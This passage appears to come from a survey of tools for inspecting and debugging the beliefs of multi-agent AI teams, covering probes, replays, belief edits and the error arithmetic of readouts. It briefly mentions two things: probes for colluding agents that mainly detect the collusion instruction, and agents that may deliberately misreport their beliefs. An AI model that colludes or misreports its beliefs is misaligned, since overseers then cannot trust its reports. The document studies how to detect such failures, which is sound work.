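Moore and colleagues asked the paediatrician about the same case in several ways. In one version, they asked for a choice of stance towards an infectious cause, from sceptical to believing. In another, they asked for a list of possible diagnoses and the most likely one. In a third, they asked for the list and then for a stance.

| Visit | Choice of stance | Most likely diagnosis | List, then stance |
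|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptical | Viral sore throat | Sceptical |
| 2 | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 10 | Sceptical | PANDAS | Sceptical |
| 15 | Neutral | PANDAS | Believes |

PANS is a broader diagnosis for the same sudden symptoms, whatever triggered them. The paediatrician agent named PANDAS by the tenth visit when asked for a diagnosis, but was still sceptical when asked for its stance at the same point. Moore and colleagues suggest that asking for diagnoses makes the model drop the role of a cautious paediatrician and reason like a detective.

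Part of the difference may arise because a doctor can think PANDAS the most likely of ten diagnoses, at 25%, and still be sceptical of it. The first and third questions make a fairer comparison because they offer the same stances, and their answers differed only at the last visit shown. Moore and colleagues do not report repeating this comparison, so that difference could be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the questions affected the case. Moore and colleagues report that the questions changed nothing else, but also that the paediatrician agent that named the diagnosis early acted accordingly. Its private answer may have influenced what it did next. Questioning a copy of the agent and discarding the answer, as MafiaScope does, would rule this out.

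Sensitivity to wording seems to vary between models. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that a patient had a given disease, then reworded the question to say that the answer would be scored by its squared error. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed their answers about as much as when asked the original question twice, while Llama 4 Scout changed its answers considerably more. Repeating the same question would also be useful in a debugger, because a developer should know how much answers vary when nothing has changed before treating a changed answer as a changed belief.

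Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probability included all the information the model used. In a separate conversation, each model had to diagnose the patient or decline to. Suppose that on 100 occasions an agent says there is a 60% chance that B has finished, and it goes ahead on 50 of them. If B had finished on 40 of those 50 occasions but only 20 of the other 50, the agent's choice reflects information that its stated probability leaves out. Every model failed this test on all four sets of patients. Knowing the choice as well as the probability improved predictions of the disease by only about 5% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, but by 15% for Llama.

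This test needs many cases with known answers, so a developer with only one failed run cannot use it. It also may not catch an agent that deliberately misreports its beliefs. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found another mismatch, between the probabilities a model gives for its own choices and those implied by the choices it actually makes.

### Replaying a case with altered evidence

In one replay, Moore and colleagues gave all the doctors a bulletin reporting that the American Academy of Pediatrics had recognised infection-triggered cases as a research topic. The paediatrician, which had been sceptical and then neutral without the bulletin, was now neutral by the third visit and believed in an infectious cause by the fifteenth. Every specialist's stance shifted except the neurologist's. Other documents and arguments had little effect, so the doctors seem to have responded to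 the Academy's authority as well as to the bulletin's content. In a team of software agents, it may be worth changing a message's sender but not its text.

Ask WhAI stores each response and reuses it whenever the model receives exactly the same input, so an unaltered replay is identical to the original. If the developer changes the evidence, the input changes and the model has to write new responses, which could vary by chance. Although the stored baseline is the same on every replay, it is only one of the ways the case might have gone. Users can switch this storage off, and a case of 15 visits costs about 69 cents, so 20 fresh runs of the baseline would cost about $14.

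To study the order of visits, Ask WhAI ran each of the six possible orders of three specialists three times, with the paediatrician seeing the child at the start, between specialists and at the end. Each run had 16 visits, and the doctors' belief in an infectious cause was scored from 0 to 10. The scores ranged from 3 to 8 and tended to rise over the visits.

After the child saw the first specialist, the paediatrician's belief rose significantly only if that specialist was the rheumatologist. After the child had seen two specialists, it was lower if neither was the rheumatologist. The rheumatologist's belief was higher when the neurologist had seen the child first than when the psychiatrist had.

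These results show that the order changed what the paediatrician believed along the way. Moore and colleagues do not report comparing its final beliefs, after it had heard from everyone, across the six orders. The order also changed the evidence, because a test result appears in the record only after a doctor has requested the test. The paediatrician may have deferred to the rheumatologist or read results that the rheumatologist obtained first. Releasing the same results at the same visits in every order would separate these explanations.

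### One mistake in three debuggers

Suppose agent B is checking the two tables in a report. It tells C, the coordinator, that the first table is done. C tells A that B has finished checking, and A publishes the report with an error in the second table. Jason works on a different kind of agent from AGDebugger and Ask WhAI, so imagine that the developer has built the team once in Jason and once with language models.

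In the Jason version, the mind inspector would show these entries just before A publishes.

| Agent | Stored belief | Current intention |
|---|---|---|
| A | `finished(b, checking)[source(c)]` | Publish the report |
| B | `finished(b, table1)[source(self)]` | Check the second table |
| C | `finished(b, table1)[source(b)]` | None |

A's false belief came from C. C's own belief is true, so the fault must lie in how C passed it on. The developer would look at C's program and might find a plan that reports all the checking as finished whenever B finishes anything. A's plan for publishing has `finished(b, checking)` as its condition, so the false belief affected whether A published. With the same team in Jadex, the developer could also change the belief to false and see whether A waits.

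The source labels would also help explain a failed repair. Suppose B notices the mistake and sends A a message withdrawing the claim. In Jason, such a message removes only a belief that came from the same sender. A's belief came from C, so A would keep it and still publish.

The inspector would not flag the mismatch between A and B. The developer has to open both agents and compare them, which is easy with three agents but tedious with ten. MOSAIC Viewer makes this comparison automatically for robots. If the developer opens the inspector after B has finished the second table, A's belief will look true unless someone kept a history.

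In the language-model version, AGDebugger would show B's message about the first table, C's message to A and A's decision to publish. A careful reader would notice that C claimed more than B did. The developer could return to C's message, change it to "B has checked the first table only. Please publish the report", switch publication to a test site because a published report cannot be recalled, and run the team again. If A waits in most of the edited runs and in none of the unedited ones, the false claim probably caused A to publish. If A publishes anyway, it may have misread the message or may simply do whatever C asks, and the developer could not tell which from the messages alone.

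They would not show what C believed either. C may have misunderstood B, or it may have understood and worded its message badly. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a real misunderstanding. Alice told Bob that she was exploring an office and would take objects to the bed, and the language model recorded a belief that the bed was in the office. The developers could identify the mistake because their agents wrote down their beliefs about each other.

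With a tool like Ask WhAI, the developer could stop the team after C's message and ask C what B has finished. If C answers "the first table", it probably understood B, and the developer should change how C writes its messages. If C answers "everything", it misread B. The developer could also ask B what A thinks B has finished. B's answer would be a second-order belief, and it might explain why B did not warn anyone.

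The question would need careful wording, because "Has B really finished?" might prompt A to look for a problem it had not considered. "What is B working on now?" is safer. Several fresh copies of A should get the same question. Whatever they answer, the original A may have published without considering B at all.

The developer could then replay the case with B's original message added to what A sees. If A now says that B is still checking the second table but publishes anyway, correcting A's belief is not enough. A log in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* shows this kind of failure. An agent believed that Bob was in a certain office and still chose to go there itself, duplicating his work. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes how this can happen when an agent updates its belief about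 a teammate but keeps its earlier plan. Its remedy is to make the agent replan when the teammate's behaviour contradicts what the agent had assumed. In the publishing team, A would have to check its plan against B's progress just before releasing the report.

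## How the cases compare: whose error is it, and does the belief matter?

The developer of the publishing team could check A's belief against a log of B's work. Inspectors often have less evidence than that. The eight cases differ in how directly a tool can read a belief and what the inspector can check it against.

| Case | Where the belief is | How the tool reads it | What researchers compared it with | Did they change it? | What a person sees |
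|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots' worldviews (MOSAIC Viewer) | A table in each robot's memory | Copies the entries | Each robot's own value for itself | No | Differences, schedules and a map |
| Landmark agents | Activations | Linear probe | Where the partner ended up | No; later studies edited activations, with mixed results | Probe accuracy at each step |
| Labelled belief layer | A layer reserved for beliefs | Directly | True values from the simulator | No | Named values, but no display |
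| Hanabi belief networks | The player's activations | A separate network guesses the hand from the game so far | The actual cards | No; some new players received the network's state | Probabilities for each card |
| Characters in stories | Activations | Linear probes | What the story implies | Yes, and answers changed | Probe accuracy and changed answers |
| Poker profiles (TriEx) | Scores and text in the prompt | Directly | Rankings of fixed-strategy players | Yes, with little effect beyond chance | Five scores and a short description |
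| Hidden roles (AmongUs-X, MafiaScope) | Implicit in a language model | Questions to the agent or a copy | Assigned roles, or other agents' answers | No; MafiaScope changed speeches and votes | In MafiaScope, a timeline of suspicions |
| Software debuggers | A stored list in Jason, otherwise implicit | Mind inspector, messages or questions | Whatever the developer knows | They changed messages or evidence; Jadex can edit a belief | Beliefs with sources, messages or answers |

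A tool that copies an agent's stored belief is unlikely to misread it, so if the belief doesn't match the standard it is compared with, either the agent or the standard is probably wrong. A tool that has to infer the belief may also cause a mismatch by inferring it incorrectly.

### The same score from different errors

Suppose a technician wants to know whether robot A thinks robot B has enough charge to reach the far wing. A is right with probability a, and the tool reads A's belief correctly with probability r, whether or not A is right. The tool's report is true if both are right. It is also true if both are wrong, because two errors cancel on a yes-or-no question. The share of reports that match the truth is therefore

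m = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

| | A right 80%, tool right 90% | A right 90%, tool right 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 72% |
| Both wrong, so the report is true | 2% | 2% |
| Only A wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Only the tool wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Reports that match the truth | 74% | 74% |
| Share of mismatches the tool causes | 31% | 69% |

The technician would see 74% with either agent. But a perfect tool would raise that to 80% for the less accurate agent and 90% for the more accurate one, so the repair money should be spent differently in the two cases.

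The formula can be rewritten as

2m − 1 = (2a − 1)(2r − 1).

With m at 0.74, the right-hand side has to equal 0.48, and many pairs of values for a and r satisfy that. If both A and the tool do better than chance, A could be right anywhere from 74% of the time (with a perfect tool) to 100% (with a tool that is right 74% of the time). Adding more possible answers would not solve the problem, because with three equally likely wrong turns the errors would cancel less often, but swapping a and r would still leave the score unchanged.

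The calculation also assumes that the tool's mistakes are independent of A's. Suppose A is right 80% of the time and the tool reports A's beliefs correctly 90% of the time. If the tool erred only when A was right, its reports would match the truth 70% of the time. If it erred only when A was wrong, they would match the truth 90% of the time, more often than A's beliefs do. A readout that is more accurate than the agent's behaviour should therefore make an inspector suspicious, although an agent may also know something and fail to use it.

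### Beliefs known to be false

An inspector can test the tool on situations where A's belief and the truth differ. Suppose A is right in 80 of 100 tests. A tool that ignored A and reported the truth would score 80% overall but zero on the 20 tests where A is wrong. Zhu and colleagues built this test into their stories by labelling the character's belief separately from the truth. For a robot, the technician could create such a case by telling A that B is fully charged and then draining B's battery.

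This check assumes that A came to believe what its evidence supported. The technician could keep only the tests in which A also acts on the false belief, but the beliefs in those tests may be the easiest to read.

Cases where A certainly knows the truth are also useful, because any mismatch there must come from the tool. They can't replace cases where A's belief is false, since a tool that reported the truth whatever A believed would pass every true-belief case. The tool's accuracy may also differ between true and false beliefs, in which case no single value of r describes it.

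### What the input already gives away

A tool may do well because the answer was easy to get without the agent. Matiisen and colleagues ran their probes on the raw observation as well as on the hidden layers, and noticed when a probe could score well by always naming the same landmark. Both controls are easy to run. However, a probe's failure on the raw observation doesn't necessarily show that the agent worked out the answer, because the probe may have been too simple to find it there. A more powerful probe would give a better idea of how much the observation contains.

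Zhu and colleagues traced which words in a story most influenced the readout. These included words describing the character's aims, the event that changed the situation and whether the character noticed it, which are the right evidence for a belief. But the method measures only roughly how sensitive the readout is to each word, so a probe that relied too heavily on a phrase such as "does not see" might give much the same result.

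The training examples need the same scrutiny, because a probe trained to separate two groups of agents may learn any difference between them. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) reported that probes for colluding agents largely detected the instruction to collude rather than the agent's choice to collude.

### Changing the belief

The checks so far concern what the tool reads. To find out whether the belief affects the agent's behavior, an inspector has to change the belief and watch what the agent does.

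Sahin and colleagues also tested how such an edit works. The signal for an outdated belief made later attention heads attend to the object's old location. When the researchers reset those heads' queries, which determine where in the text they attend, the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. Copying only the altered queries into an otherwise unedited run shifted the answer in the same direction as the full edit, but by less. The edit therefore worked at least partly by redirecting attention, not just by disrupting the model.

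Even when editing activations changes behaviour, that doesn't establish what the activations are about. The signal from photographs also worked on beliefs. Sahin and colleagues tested a story with no character or photograph in it as well, and the heads that retrieved the answer were largely the same as in the belief stories, with a correlation of 0.91. An inspector needs further evidence before calling the signal a belief about a particular agent.

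Zhu and colleagues took a direction from questions about what a character believes and used it on questions about what the character will do. Mistral's accuracy on mistaken characters rose from 30% to 40%, and the rate at which it got both versions of a story right rose from 26% to 33%. These modest gains are a little evidence that the direction carries information about a belief, since one would expect such a direction to help on the new task.

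All these tests assume that the edit changes the intended belief and little else. They need a control, such as a random edit of the same size or a rerun with no edit, because actions can change for other reasons. With the poker profiles, most of the changed actions would have changed without the edit. The tests also need a decision that ought to depend on the belief.

### A second readout

A second tool that works in a different way can separate A's errors from the tools' errors without any edit. Suppose the technician's two tools are equally accurate and each matches the truth 74% of the time. If A is right 80% of the time and each tool reads A's belief correctly 90% of the time, the tools will agree with each other in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). If A is right 90% of the time and each tool reads A's belief correctly 80% of the time, they will agree in only 68%. Their agreement rate therefore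 distinguishes two situations that look the same when each tool is compared only with the truth.

This works only if the tools make their mistakes independently. If both misread A in the same cases, they will always agree. The technician would then conclude that the tools were perfect, attribute every error to A, and estimate that A was right only 74% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, extended the idea to 16 readouts. They took 500 cases in each of three subjects, one of which was Werewolf. Some questions asked how likely it was that a certain player was the werewolf, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out. The researchers then looked for a single number z for each case, the model's degree of belief, that would account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

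log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

with β above zero, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

For highly capable models, a single number, z, was enough to predict the answers well. When z was inferred from the probability questions, the predicted decisions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting the probability answers from the decisions worked about as well. For the best models, the answer to a single probability question had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, which is useful when only one question can be asked.

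Weaker models were less consistent, but their beliefs may not have been the cause. Suppose a model should act when the probability is above one third. The prompt can state that threshold, say that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins two points or loses one. All three describe the same choice, but weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the choice was described as a bet. Two readouts of the same belief can therefore disagree because the model turns that belief into an answer differently in each case.

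Smolin and Wilder assume the answers are independent once z is fixed. If long transcripts made a model say "yes" more often whatever the question, z would include that habit, which would then be mistaken for belief. Allowing a second hidden number per case did not detectably improve the predictions, which is mildly reassuring. The questions were also about recorded games, so the results do not show what an agent would do while playing.

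A second readout can also miss the agent's own belief. The researchers had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each line of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. MafiaScope's copies share the playing agent's conversation, but an agent may reach its view through reasoning that never enters that conversation, and a copy may then reach a different view.

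Asking several copies of the same model about a teammate reduces error less than asking independent observers would. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how often language models misread their teammates. When the models had evidence about the teammate, the error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three observers running the same model all misread a teammate was 16% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus, compared with 3.4% and 0.15% if their errors had been independent.

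Tools that work differently avoid some of these shared mistakes but may measure different things. In TriEx, language models and fixed rules both scored the agents' explanations, and their scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.39. Wang and colleagues had expected moderate agreement at best, because the rules judged the action while the models also read the reasoning. We can't tell from such a low correlation which score to trust.

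### Correcting the agent and validating the tool

Researchers who talk of aligning beliefs with the ground truth may want to correct the agents, which they can do by sending A a fresh message about B's battery. They may instead want to validate the tool. In that case, its output should match what A believes about the battery rather than the battery's actual state, even when A is wrong.

Training a readout on the truth mixes up these aims. Take agent A, which is right 80% of the time, and the tool that reads A's beliefs correctly 90% of the time. Improving the tool until it reads A perfectly would raise its match with the truth from 74% to only 80%. Training it to predict the truth could raise that match from 74% to 100%, if the activations contain enough information. But the tool would then misread A whenever A was wrong, so its accuracy in reading A's beliefs would fall from 90% to 80%.

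The labelled layer of Oguntola and colleagues is a harder case because it is part of the agent. Training this layer on the truth corrects the agent if the layers that choose its actions rely on it. Otherwise, the agent gains an accurate description of the world but doesn't use it, and might walk into a locked door even though its belief layer correctly represents the door as locked. The training loss would fall in both cases, and only a test of the agent's behaviour could tell them apart.

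Second-order beliefs add a third possible error, in reading the other agents' answers. Karpov and colleagues compare an agent's prediction of who suspects it with those answers, which are also readouts. Suppose the agent is right about the others 90% of the time, and the tool reads the prediction and the answer each correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and the question is yes-or-no, the two readouts would match only about 76% of the time. An inspector who blamed every mismatch on the agent would estimate its accuracy at about 76% instead of 90%.

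It seems best to validate the tool first, on beliefs made false on purpose, and then keep it unchanged while correcting the agent. If both change at once, nobody can tell which one improved the score.

### When a false belief does harm

Even a belief that the agent acts on may not be worth correcting first. Beaumaster and Schrater give a simple rule for when acting on beliefs pays. Set the scale so that doing nothing scores 0 and acting on a correct belief scores 1, and let ℓ be the score for acting on a wrong belief. An agent that is right with probability a can expect

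a + (1 − a)ℓ.

If a wrong action scores −3, acting is worthwhile when the agent is right more than 75% of the time. If it scores −9, that threshold rises to 90%. Robot A is right 80% of the time, so it should act on its belief about B in the first situation and do something safer in the second, although its belief is equally accurate in both.

The effect of shared mistakes also depends on how many team members must be right. Suppose two robots each judge whether B can make the trip, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If the delivery needs only one of them to be right, it fails 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when they always make the same mistake. If it needs both to be right, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with shared ones. Average accuracy is 80% in every case, so it doesn't show these differences.

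Beaumaster and Schrater found both problems in practice. In a task-assignment test, a rule based on accuracy rejected trained classifiers in 33 of 35 combinations where using them would have helped because they rarely made the harmful kind of error. In Hanabi, where shared errors did more damage, the same kind of rule accepted language models that made the team worse.

An agent can also make a bad decision despite a correct belief. In one MafiaScope game, Gray's last report before the vote correctly named Logan as Mafia and called Bailey a villager, but Gray then voted against Bailey. Correcting Gray's reported belief could not have fixed that vote. An inspector would need to examine how Gray chose its target, or whether the report reflected its view.

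### What the displays gave people

Displays have been most successful at helping people find differences. MOSAIC Viewer computes them, and MafiaScope searches for moments when the group's suspicions shift. A person using AGDebugger still has to read the messages to notice a contradiction, though Epperson and colleagues added an overview to help with long conversations.

A report of no difference is harder to interpret than a report of a difference. MOSAIC Viewer's comparison panels cover only battery charge, communication links and whether a robot is in a science zone, because these directly affect the schedule. They would not flag a disagreement about where a robot is. MafiaScope's search for shifts requires every living agent to rank all the suspects and name a single top suspect at two consecutive steps. Only 361 of 672 recorded games contained any such pair of steps. If MafiaScope reports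 no shift, the agents may have kept their views, or one of them may have given an incomplete answer.

Finding the cause of a disagreement took more than a list of differences between the agents' beliefs. With MOSAIC Viewer, an operator could see that two groups of robots disagreed, then see on the map that weak radio links joined the same two groups. Jason's source labels show which agent passed on a false belief. AGDebugger and MafiaScope let people test a suspected cause by changing a message and rerunning the team, which is slower than reading labels but can reveal causes that no label records.

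Users had the least help in deciding when to trust a summary. In *A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems' Worldviews*, one participant saw that a single robot had finished its science tasks and concluded that the whole team had. Seven of the 12 participants checked the summary of science tasks against the timeline in their first scenario, and three still did in their last. They had learned that the display matched the robots' records, so they had good reason to stop checking for display errors, but the records themselves could still be wrong. MafiaScope keeps the raw answer behind each displayed value, so a user can check the display against what the agent wrote.

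A display could at least show the tool's error rate beside each warning. Suppose it warns of a false belief whenever the tool's readout differs from the truth. If the agent is right 80% of the time and the tool is right 90% of the time, 69% of the warnings would be correct. If those figures were swapped, only 31% would be correct, and an operator who trusted the display would mostly be correcting robots that had made no mistake.
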